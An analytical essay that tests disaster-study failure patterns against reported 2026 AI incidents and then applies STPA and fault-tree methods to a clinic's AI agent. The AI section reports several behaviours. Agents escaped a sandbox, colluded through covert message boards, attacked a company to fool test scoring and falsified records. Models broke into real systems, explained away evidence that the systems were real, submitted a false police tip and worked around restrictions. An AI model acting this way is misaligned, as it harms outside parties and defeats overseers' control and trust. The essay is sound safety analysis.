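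The original spacing is harder to dismiss as chance. The four gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random between them, all four gaps are 28 years or more only about once in 1,400 tries. But that calculation assumes that the accidents were not chosen for their dates, and Sibly and Walker had 143 accidents to choose from. Even if they chose by cause and ignored the dates, deciding which failures count as a new type of behaviour takes judgment, as the Minneapolis case shows.

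Sibly and Walker's mechanism has held up better than the date. As their account would lead us to expect, the sideways push of a walking crowd has little effect on a short, heavy bridge but a large effect on a long, light one. Auckland's harbour bridge swayed under protesters in 1975, and the Golden Gate Bridge swayed under the crowd at its fiftieth birthday in 1987, but footbridge designers generally treated these warnings as oddities. An engineer who had read Sibly and Walker in 1995 would have had good reason to ask which minor force might become important on the next footbridge.

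Petroski knew the mechanism as well as anyone, but he expected the next failure in cable-stayed bridges. The mechanism describes how a failure develops, not where the next one will occur. The five cases also leave out every type of bridge that engineers made longer and lighter without trouble. The forecast may look wrong because the vibrating cables were a real warning that engineers acted on in time. Petroski, however, thought the cable dampers had made engineers confident about a problem they still did not fully understand.

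### Small accidents and large ones

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers usually draw this as a pyramid, and many have concluded that a workplace with few small accidents is unlikely to have a large one, and that preventing small accidents will prevent large ones.

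BP's refinery in Texas City is the standard counterexample to the idea that a low injury rate means a low risk of disaster. On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a section of a unit when explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, at a cost of more than $1.5 billion (Reiman, 2023, *BP Texas City 2005 Refinery Explosion*). The refinery had a low injury rate at the time. Federal investigators found that injury rates had also misled the regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which concentrated its inspections on workplaces with many injuries and so paid too little attention to the risk of fires and explosions.

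The same thing happened at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington. According to Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*, the refiners' trade association gave it a gold award for safety in both 2006 and 2007. In April 2010 an explosion there killed seven workers. An OSHA official complained that the association gave such awards "based solely on a lack of slips, trips and falls".

A slip on a wet floor and an explosion have different causes, so there is no reason to expect a count of slips to predict explosions. Small fires are more closely related to large ones. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade body, advised its members in 2010 that a fire causing as little as $2,500 of damage may reveal "a weakness that can be corrected before a higher consequence event occurs". The Center for Public Integrity (2011), a news organisation, quotes this advice and counts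 at least 80 fires at 59 American refineries in a little over two years.

The advice is sensible for a refinery manager, who can find out why the fire started and repair the fault. It helps an outsider much less in predicting which refinery will have the next disaster, because most of those 59 had nothing worse than a small fire in that time.

Two refinery disasters cannot show that injury rates are useless everywhere. In the sample of 70 refineries, injuries and chemical releases were both related to a refinery's resources, so a high injury rate may still be a mild warning sign. But it is dangerous to treat a low rate as proof that the plant itself is safe.

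### Asking staff about safety

Some companies look beyond accident figures and ask employees whether they can report problems freely, or whether managers put production first. Investigators often find a poor safety culture after a disaster. ABS Group's *Factors that Impact Safety Performance*, a table by an engineering consultancy, lists the findings after one refinery explosion. The company had not created an open and trusting environment at every refinery, it measured and rewarded personal safety, and its staff probably reported too few near misses.

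Findings like these can't show that a survey would have predicted the explosion, because the people who made them already knew about it. A proper test would survey many plants first and then wait for major accidents, but these are so rare that the wait would be impractically long. If one plant in 1,000 has a major accident each year, a researcher who surveyed 100 plants and followed them for ten years would expect to see only one, which is too few for a useful statistical analysis.

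Researchers can get results sooner by comparing the surveys with injuries, which are common. But low injury rates at Texas City did not mean a low risk of explosion, and a survey might predict broken wrists very well and still fail to predict explosions. Some near misses also go unreported. The plants where people are most afraid to speak may have the fewest on record, and their staff may be just as guarded when they fill in a questionnaire.

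### What rocket launches show about learning

In *Failing to Learn* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied whether organisations that launch rockets into orbit learn more from their failures or their successes. They looked at more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Of these, 426 (about 9 per cent) failed, so the study also includes thousands of launches that succeeded.

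strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* summarises the results. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail afterwards than those with no failures on record. Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly the lessons faded. A year later, an organisation still had 89 per cent of what it had learned from a failure but only 34 per cent of what it had learned from a success. If those rates continued, about 79 per cent and 12 per cent would be left after two years.

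This is good evidence for one of the patterns, the habit of taking past success as proof of safety. An unbroken record of success was, if anything, a slightly bad sign. But organisations that gave up after a few failures have no later launches to count, so those that carried on may have been better at learning from the start.

Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learned little from near misses and small failures. Desai's example was the foam strike of October 2002, which NASA did little to investigate because the shuttle, Atlantis, had completed its mission. Only the loss of Columbia led to a full inquiry, which made 29 recommendations. Desai explains in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that a failure makes managers search for solutions and puts them in a more open frame of mind.

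These results concern what an organisation learns from its own launches. Using failure patterns is harder because people have to learn from other organisations' accidents, perhaps in another industry. If Desai is right that managers search for solutions because they have just failed, reading about another organisation's failure may not have the same effect.

### Nuclear precursors

After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to collect reports of incidents from every plant and circulate the lessons. The plant's owners could have known about an earlier valve failure at Davis-Besse, and the president of the utility later said that poor sharing of experience had contributed significantly to the accident. *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) points out that the industry also hoped the institute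 would help it avoid further regulation.

Carroll calls these events precursors, meaning events that have to happen for a particular accident to occur but have not yet led to one. The idea draws on the psychologist James Reason's picture of a plant's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. This picture explains why precursors are common and accidents rare. Suppose a plant has four independent defences and each fails one time in ten when a problem reaches it. All four will fail together about once in 10,000 problems, so the first defence will fail about 1,000 times for every accident.

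The programme made people report more. By about 2004 a typical nuclear plant was identifying more than 2,000 problems a year, and Carroll estimates that a decade earlier staff would have ignored 90 per cent of them. Carroll considers the sharing of knowledge a success overall, but says the industry forgets lessons and has to relearn them. One reason is that the teams investigating incidents wanted to find underlying causes, while their managers wanted something they could fix quickly, so managers sometimes weakened recommendations or rejected them because of the cost.

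A more specific warning sign is withdrawal from industry activities, which Carroll regards as one of the first cultural signs of trouble. The Millstone plant in Connecticut had struggled to pay for a third reactor, and in the 1980s it withdrew from industry activities it considered inessential, which cut it off from what other plants were learning. An outsider could check for this kind of withdrawal without internal documents, so it is easier to test than most patterns on the lists.

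It is harder to say whether the programme prevented accidents. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but the utilities all bought new safety equipment, rewrote their procedures and retrained their operators at around the same time, and there is no group of plants without the programme to compare them with. There were also too few meltdowns before 1979 to give a reliable earlier rate.

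### Dangers that turned out not to be real

Critics of the European Environment Agency's favoured precautionary approach argue that a government that acted on every early warning would make many needless rules. The agency looked for examples of this for its first volume. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency found none strong enough to include, though it named the Y2K computer bug as one to examine later.

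In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm and checked each one against expert reviews. They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist.

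Only four of the 88 passed: the swine flu that American authorities expected in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. The costs were mainly economic, but the response to swine flu led to some deaths.

| What Hansen and Tickner found | Example |
|---|---|
| A real risk (about a third of the cases) | Acid rain, which damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States |
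| The evidence is still uncertain (about another third) | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | The supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| A false positive (four cases) | Food irradiation |

The few remaining cases fell into other groups, such as those in which action against one risk had created another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. A commentary published by the Cambridge Network, a British business association, objects that this conclusion depends heavily on their definition, which excludes any alarm that never led to regulation, however wrong it was. For example, the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, but it is not among the four.

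Hansen and Tickner asked whether precaution leads governments to regulate too much. Their definition suits that question, but not the question of whether warnings are reliable. Their 88 cases also can't show what share of all warnings come true, because a handful of authors had picked most of them for looking false. About a third were real, which is rather striking given that selection, but a random sample of warnings could give a quite different figure.

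Hansen and Tickner found few similarities among the four false positives in when or why people came to believe in the risk. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they do not suggest that a false alarm can be recognised by its features.

### How Perrow's own warnings have fared

Perrow made recommendations about particular technologies in 1984, and enough time has passed to compare them with what happened.

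| Technology | Perrow's advice | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Abandon it | Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 |
| Nuclear weapons | Abandon them | No accidental nuclear explosion or war |
| Recombinant DNA | Restrict research | No established disaster, and routine use in making medicines such as insulin |
| Chemical plants | Tolerate and improve them | The gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984, which killed thousands |
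| Air traffic | Tolerate and improve it | Many more flights and far fewer accidents per flight |

Perrow's advice on nuclear power looks fairly good, and his milder advice on air traffic has held up well. But the accidents at Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima give his theory little support. The first two were not system accidents according to *Accidents, Normal*, and at Fukushima a single large wave overwhelmed the defences. All three involved technologies that Perrow considered dangerous, but complexity and tight coupling did not cause them in the way his theory describes. His advice also rested on each technology's potential for catastrophe and the cost of replacing it, which don't depend on its place in his grid of complexity and coupling.

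The grid is a poor guide to how often things go wrong. It puts aircraft, recombinant DNA and nuclear plants in the same cell, but their records since then have little in common. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory is vague and, in some crucial respects, appears to be wrong.

Nuclear weapons are the most interesting case because the feared disaster has not happened. The political scientist Scott Sagan chose the handling of American nuclear weapons, mainly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as a hard test of Perrow's theory. He expected the theory to do poorly but found strong support for it in the near misses. Studying a system that has avoided catastrophe is better than studying only disasters. However, a war would also have supported the theory, so it is not obvious what could have counted against it, apart from an almost complete absence of close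 calls.

Judging the advice on nuclear power also requires comparing nuclear power with whatever would have replaced it. Perrow wrote about accidents and deliberately left out the harm that burning coal and oil does in normal operation. A country that followed his advice in 1984 and burned more coal would have avoided the risk of a meltdown but had more deaths from air pollution, which a record of accidents would not include.

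## Whether the patterns foretold the AI failures seen so far

In 2026, AI models taking safety tests broke into real computer systems several times, and the organisations running the tests published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Researchers had described most of the failure patterns years or decades earlier, when they could not have known about these incidents. The incidents are therefore a better test of the patterns than another study of Challenger would be.

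### A rule for giving credit

A pattern earns credit only if someone stated it before the event, and precisely enough to be wrong.

Researchers described these patterns years before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. Turner described unnoticed warnings in 1978, Toft and Reynolds wrote about shared components in 2005, and Amodei and colleagues predicted more reward hacking in 2016. Barkett and colleagues cite the escape as support for their argument, so they did not predict it, although the mechanisms they list come from older work.

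Precision is harder to judge. A precise version of Turner's idea is that some staff will see a warning sign, but the people who decide whether to carry on will not learn what it meant. An incident could contradict this if nobody saw a sign, or if the people in charge understood it and went ahead anyway.

All the 2026 incidents are failures, so they can test only claims about how AI systems fail, not about which companies are more likely to fail.

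### OpenAI's early warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered the wider intrusion on 19 July, but its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

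| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents in a software service that many test and training runs share |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using these messages and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' messages and to the test behind them, and the on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
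| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | Tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to their link with Hugging Face |

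This fits the precise version of Turner's pattern well. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know that the agents had built a message board or why their communication mattered. Yet one group of staff had seen the messages in late May, and another had traced them to the test on 27 June. The leaders repaired the shared service and closed the routes the agents had used, which would have been a sensible response to an ordinary break-in. The repairs happened to erase the message board, but the agents built a new one on 8 July.

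The decision of 27 June is stronger evidence than the sighting in late May. Hindsight can make a single odd observation look like a clear warning, and OpenAI does not say how many other oddities its teams saw that month. But on 27 June the staff had correctly worked out much of what the agents were doing, and still thought the test could continue. OpenAI's accounts do not give their reasons. The staff may have considered such behaviour normal in a hacking test, which would resemble what Vaughan found at NASA.

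OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas at NASA the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that the launch was dangerous.

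Perrow's theory fits only in part. OpenAI meant most of its test runs to be isolated from each other, but many shared a service and login details, so agents in one run could affect agents in another. This is a good example of interactive complexity. Tight coupling was largely missing, since two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face, which gave people plenty of time to step in.

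They had less time once the attack was under way. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system was not running on these tests. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

Nearly everything the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Its first account, published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), did not mention the events of May and June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI limited the period that outside investigators could examine. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mainly covers the agents' actions between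 7 and 13 July. The report's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, so no independent body has yet published an account of why the staff made the decisions they did.

### Anthropic's two diagnoses

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models taking hacking tests had broken into the real systems of three organisations. A partner company, Irregular, had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

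Neither company knew this until Anthropic's search, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions either. Checking every connection before the tests began, or watching the tests while they ran, could have revealed the mistake. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The problem resembles the one at Three Mile Island, where an indicator light showed that a valve should have closed but not whether it had. The instructions to Claude likewise described what should have been true, and nobody had checked that it was.

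Turner's pattern fits these tests less well than it fits OpenAI's. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed the break-ins before July, because the evidence was in logs that nobody had examined closely enough. Hopkins's summary of Turner does include cases in which nobody has the information, but a pattern that covers both those cases and cases in which some people knew can hardly be wrong. Only the narrower version, that some people knew, can count as a successful prediction, and it held for OpenAI but not for the break-ins at Anthropic.

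In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude's written reasoning had repeatedly described the systems it attacked as part of a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

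The change rested on experiments. Researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour unless the evidence became unambiguous, and only then did it stop. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

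The IAEA's advisers took six years to shift some of the blame for Chernobyl from the operators to the reactor's design. Anthropic revised its diagnosis after six weeks, shifting some of the blame from the test's design to the model. Both the test's design and the model could still count as root causes. The company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* interprets the September report as showing that the mistaken connection was to blame.

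An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, helps to separate the two explanations. In July 2026, Mythos 5 took actions against real people and organisations during a hacking test there. AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet, as it normally did. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the model still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. A mistaken connection therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the tests also differed in other ways. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but called the incident serious. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took some of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, so the problem was not confined to one company's models.

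It is also hard to say how often such incidents happen, because the rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure is about one in five. Anthropic's total covers every run in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and probably includes a great many in which Claude had no reason to try.

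### Signs of pressure and normalization

Anthropic's accounts contain some evidence that organisational pressure had weakened its checks. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the practice tasks its models learn from, faster than its staff and software could vet them. In April it stopped changes to these environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

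This resembles the "rush work" on Chernov and Sornette's list, and Maas had warned in 2018 that competition could lead AI developers to skimp on testing. But Anthropic noticed the problem and slowed down three months before it learned of the break-ins, whereas NASA kept flying. Anthropic suspects that flawed training contributed to the incidents but has not found a definite root cause. OpenAI does not say in its accounts whether a deadline affected its decision to resume testing.

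There is also partial evidence for Vaughan's normalization of deviance. According to the September account, Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after earlier calling the practice unethical. Despite these warning signs, Anthropic's checks before release failed to reveal how severe the behaviour could be. But neither of Anthropic's accounts records staff deciding that the milder behaviour was acceptable, whereas Vaughan had such a record for the O-rings.

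### What theories about AI got right

Amodei and colleagues' prediction about reward hacking did well. OpenAI's test contained 898 tasks, and none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Disaster studies rarely offer such a comparison. However, agents with impossible tasks had more time to look for help as well as more reason to cheat.

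OpenAI first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR, an outside investigator, found that the models had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. They thought the scoring might reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

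About 7 per cent of the agent records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. This somewhat supports Sam Marks's suggestion that AI systems might try to deceive people before they become good at it.

An experiment supports the link between cheating in training and wider misbehaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed it to cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic had reported a similar link in November 2025, eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes that earlier study, in which an experimental model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools without being trained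 to.

Cooperation between the agents was harder to foresee. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages when they should have been working alone, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to help the group. Others refused to take part. One agent hesitated over whether an action was authorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

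OpenAI had trained some models to work in teams, and believes they kept doing so in tests where they had no permission to communicate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) had named collusion as one of three main ways groups of agents can fail. That warning came in time, but it was too general to predict that isolated agents with different tasks would find one another.

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises a more specific warning about where trouble might start. METR assessed the agents that four leading AI companies were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they would operate without permission, but could not make these deployments highly robust against people trying to shut them down. The events at OpenAI broadly match both conclusions. The agents were working inside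 the company, mainly on a model it never planned to release, and staff had shut down the last known version of that family of models by 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### Failures in everyday tasks

Hacking tests ask a model to attack something, but Anthropic also found problems in more ordinary work. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

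Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other cases, some on US government websites, and reports that their effects were minimal. In most, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is close to what Amodei and colleagues expected from a system that pursues a narrow objective. The false tip also resembles their concern about unsafe exploration, in which a system causes harm by trying things out. The outcome fits Perrow's theory, since the system was loosely coupled. The tip waited in a spam folder, and people had time to correct the error.

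Invented quotations in court documents are a more common failure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1499* records that a lawyer reportedly used Claude to draft a motion in a case about layoffs in the Trump administration, then filed a version with quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. A lawyer for Anthropic had apologised for a similar mistake in an earlier case. Bainbridge's work on how badly people monitor automation comes close to predicting this, since a lawyer who has seen many correct drafts has to stay alert for a rare invented quotation. But nobody knows how many lawyers checked their drafts properly and removed the errors.

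The health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs is a useful historical case because the order of events is easy to get wrong. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues revealed the problem in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

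Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 about objectives that measure the wrong thing, three years before Obermeyer and colleagues published their study. But the study used records from 2013 to 2015, so the algorithm was already failing when the warning came out. HSE found in 1995 that many control-system failures begin with a poor specification. That was early enough, but the finding is much less precise because it doesn't cover using spending to measure illness.

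### What incident databases leave out

Databases of AI incidents cover more than a few famous cases, but they have their own biases. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. More people were using AI in 2024, and more journalists were writing about its failures, so the increase doesn't show that AI had become more dangerous.

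Some failures are also much easier to discover than others. Judges and opposing lawyers check the quotations in a court filing, and the filing is usually public. An invented quotation in a company's internal memo may never be discovered. For months, neither Anthropic nor the public knew about the January break-in by a Claude model, so no database could have included it.

The way a database classifies its entries can favour one theory over another. The AI Incident Database lists AI as the main cause of an earlier case of invented legal citations, and classifies the failure as unintentional and occurring after deployment. A count of entries by cause would therefore include this case among the failures of AI models. The classification does not record why the lawyer missed the mistake, which someone following Bainbridge would want to know.

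The OECD runs a database that uses AI to write entries from news reports. Its entry on the Claude break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, lists misconfigured test environments as the cause, which was roughly Anthropic's view in July. It also lists the models' task as "event/anomaly detection", although they were trying to break into computers. Neither database usually has the internal documents that would show whether staff had raised concerns or felt rushed. A researcher relying on these entries would therefore find less evidence for Vaughan's theory than for theories about models, whatever the true causes were.

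### Keeping score

The table compares the main features of these failures with earlier statements about them. "Disaster history" includes research on older forms of automation.

| Feature | Where it appeared | Earlier statement | Foretold by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that nobody connected | OpenAI, May to July | Turner (1978) | Disaster history |
| People who do not check automated work | Court filings | Bainbridge (1983) | Disaster history |
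| Work that outpaces the checks on it | Anthropic's training environments | Chernov and Sornette on "rush work"; Maas (2018) on competition | Both |
| A shared component | OpenAI's software service; the partner behind all four Anthropic incidents | Toft and Reynolds (2005); Maas (2018) on running the same design everywhere | Both |
| A safety test as the source of harm | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI | Chernobyl as a precedent; METR's early 2026 assessment of internal agents | Both, in part |
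| Reward hacking | OpenAI | Amodei and colleagues (2016) | AI-specific theory |
| Unplanned cooperation between agents | OpenAI | Hammond and colleagues (2025) on collusion | AI-specific theory, in part |
| Treating real systems as a simulation | Anthropic | No close match | Neither |

A stricter scorer could change several of these verdicts. The row on safety tests is the weakest, because it relies on precedents and none of the three lists of patterns warns about such tests. At Chernobyl, operators disabled protections to carry out a safety test, and Uber's fatal crash in Arizona also happened during a test. In 2026, testers switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do. The two rows that cite Maas may also count one idea twice, because he took much of his argument from Perrow.

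The failure in the last row was a surprise because people had feared the reverse, that a model would recognise a test and behave better than usual. Mythos 5 treated real systems as a test and caused harm. Turner wrote about wrong assumptions, but he meant those of an organisation's staff. Someone who thinks his idea applies equally to a model would say that disaster history predicted this failure too.

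Security specialists might object that the choice between disaster history and AI theory leaves out ordinary computer security, where the most useful lessons were already known. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons of the Hugging Face break-in, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code, are older than AI. The article also advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it. METR has since examined about 1,300 of the agents' records and confirmed the attack, but the account of what happened within the organisation still depends on OpenAI.

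The table also makes the patterns look more predictive than they are, because it lists only features of failures that happened and leaves out predictions that did not come true. For example, Perrow and Maas both expected the worst accidents to unfold too quickly for people to step in, but OpenAI's staff had two weeks between a clear alert and the break-in. Nobody seems to have collected all the predictions that researchers made about AI failures before 2026, so the share that were right is unknown.

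## How failure patterns can be used to find risk in a deployed AI system

The operator of an AI system can use failure patterns without knowing how often they correctly predict failure, because a pattern can be a reason to investigate. For this to be useful, the operator has to turn the pattern into a question about the specific system, with an answer that someone can check.

Suppose a medical clinic uses an AI agent to draft replies to patients' messages. A nurse approves each reply before it goes out, but the agent can move appointments in the booking system without approval. "Organisations ignore warnings" is probably true of this clinic and most others, so it is more useful to ask what happens after the nurse rewrites a draft that overlooked a dangerous symptom. If the software only saves the new text, nobody who could change the agent will hear about the mistake.

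Testing the model alone would not reveal this. The supplier should give the model 1,000 old messages and count how many urgent ones it classes as routine. But the count would be the same whether one nurse checked the drafts or four did, and whether a rebooking took effect at once or the next morning. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the worst failures in deployed systems look plausible, involve several components, and weaken the human checks that would have caught them. Medicine had similar experience before AI. *Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* reports that a task group of American medical physicists found that radiotherapy errors came more often from workflow than from equipment and software.

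### Leveson's method, step by step

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems before anyone is hurt. The method treats safety as a control problem. People and software keep a process within safe limits by acting on it and getting feedback, and an accident can happen when this control is inadequate, even if no part has broken. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) summarises four steps from the handbook Leveson wrote with John Thomas.

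The analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. At the clinic, these include harm to a patient and the disclosure of private information. They then list the hazards that could lead to each loss. An urgent message that no clinician has read is a hazard. The patient may recover anyway, but the clinic cannot control whether that happens.

Next they draw who controls what, and what each controller learns afterwards.

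| Controller | What it controls | What it learns afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Drafts of replies, and appointment times | The booking system's response to each request |
| Nurse | Which drafts go out | The patient's next message, if there is one |
| Clinic manager | The agent's permissions and the nurse's hours | Monthly totals of messages answered |
| Supplier | The version of the model | Complaints from clinics |

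The drawing already shows a gap, since the nurse sees the drafts but nobody sees the rebookings. Rismani and colleagues add that control can shift with how people use a system. They studied software that warns doctors of possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. If a hospital required doctors to act on every alert, the software would in effect control the doctors. The clinic's nurse could be in a similar position if the manager judged nurses by how quickly they approved drafts.

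In the third step, the analysts ask when each action would be unsafe. They work through a short list of possibilities from STPA, shown here for the agent's power to move appointments.

| The action is unsafe if the agent... | Example |
|---|---|
| Does not take it | Leaves a patient with worsening symptoms in a slot three weeks away |
| Takes it | Postpones an urgent scan to make room for a routine visit |
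| Takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Cancels the old appointment before it has secured the new one |
| Stops too soon | Moves a consultation but not the blood test that has to come first |

Finally, the analysts trace how each unsafe action could come about. The agent might cancel an appointment too early because it took "request received" to mean that the new booking was complete, as the operators at Three Mile Island misread the light for the relief valve. Or another patient might have taken the new slot a few seconds earlier. The clinic could deal with both by having the booking system keep the old appointment until it confirms the new one. The analysts would then add this safeguard to the drawing and repeat the exercise, because holding two slots for one patient could leave another without any.

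### Fault trees and event trees

Older methods start from a failure. In a fault tree, the analyst picks an unwanted outcome and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could produce it. An event tree runs forwards from a first event, such as a burst pipe, and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the American nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Its analysts gave each branch a probability, which let them estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened.

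A fault tree for the clinic might start with a patient who has an urgent symptom and receives a reassuring reply. For this to happen, the agent has to misjudge the message and the nurse has to approve the draft. If the agent misjudges one urgent message in 100 and the nurse misses one bad draft in ten, the tree gives one failure in 1,000 urgent messages. But multiplying the two rates assumes that the nurse's attention does not depend on the draft. If fluent, confident drafts make the nurse miss half of the agent's mistakes, the failure rate is one in 200.

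An analyst could add this dependence to the tree, but only after thinking of it. Jackson and colleagues say that the older methods assume people can identify most ways of failing in advance. That assumption holds for a reactor with well-understood parts, but less well for a language model, which does open-ended work and can produce errors that look like good answers. STPA also relies on the analysts' imagination, but they start from a list of the actions each controller can take, which is much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong.

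*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of work mainly on self-driving vehicles, found that many researchers advocated combining STPA with other techniques, including fault trees. This makes sense because STPA does not quantify risk.

### What researchers found when they tried STPA on AI

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts list how each part or step could fail and score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They applied both methods to software that generates images from text. With each method, they found that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English slang, which often comes from marginalised groups. Only STPA led them to find that safety staff might send their requirements to the product team too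 late to be useful. The same researcher led both analyses, so what she learned from one may have influenced the other.

The sepsis study found a similar advantage over tests of the model. Even if an audit showed that the alerts were acceptably accurate, a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong alert or misunderstood a correct one.

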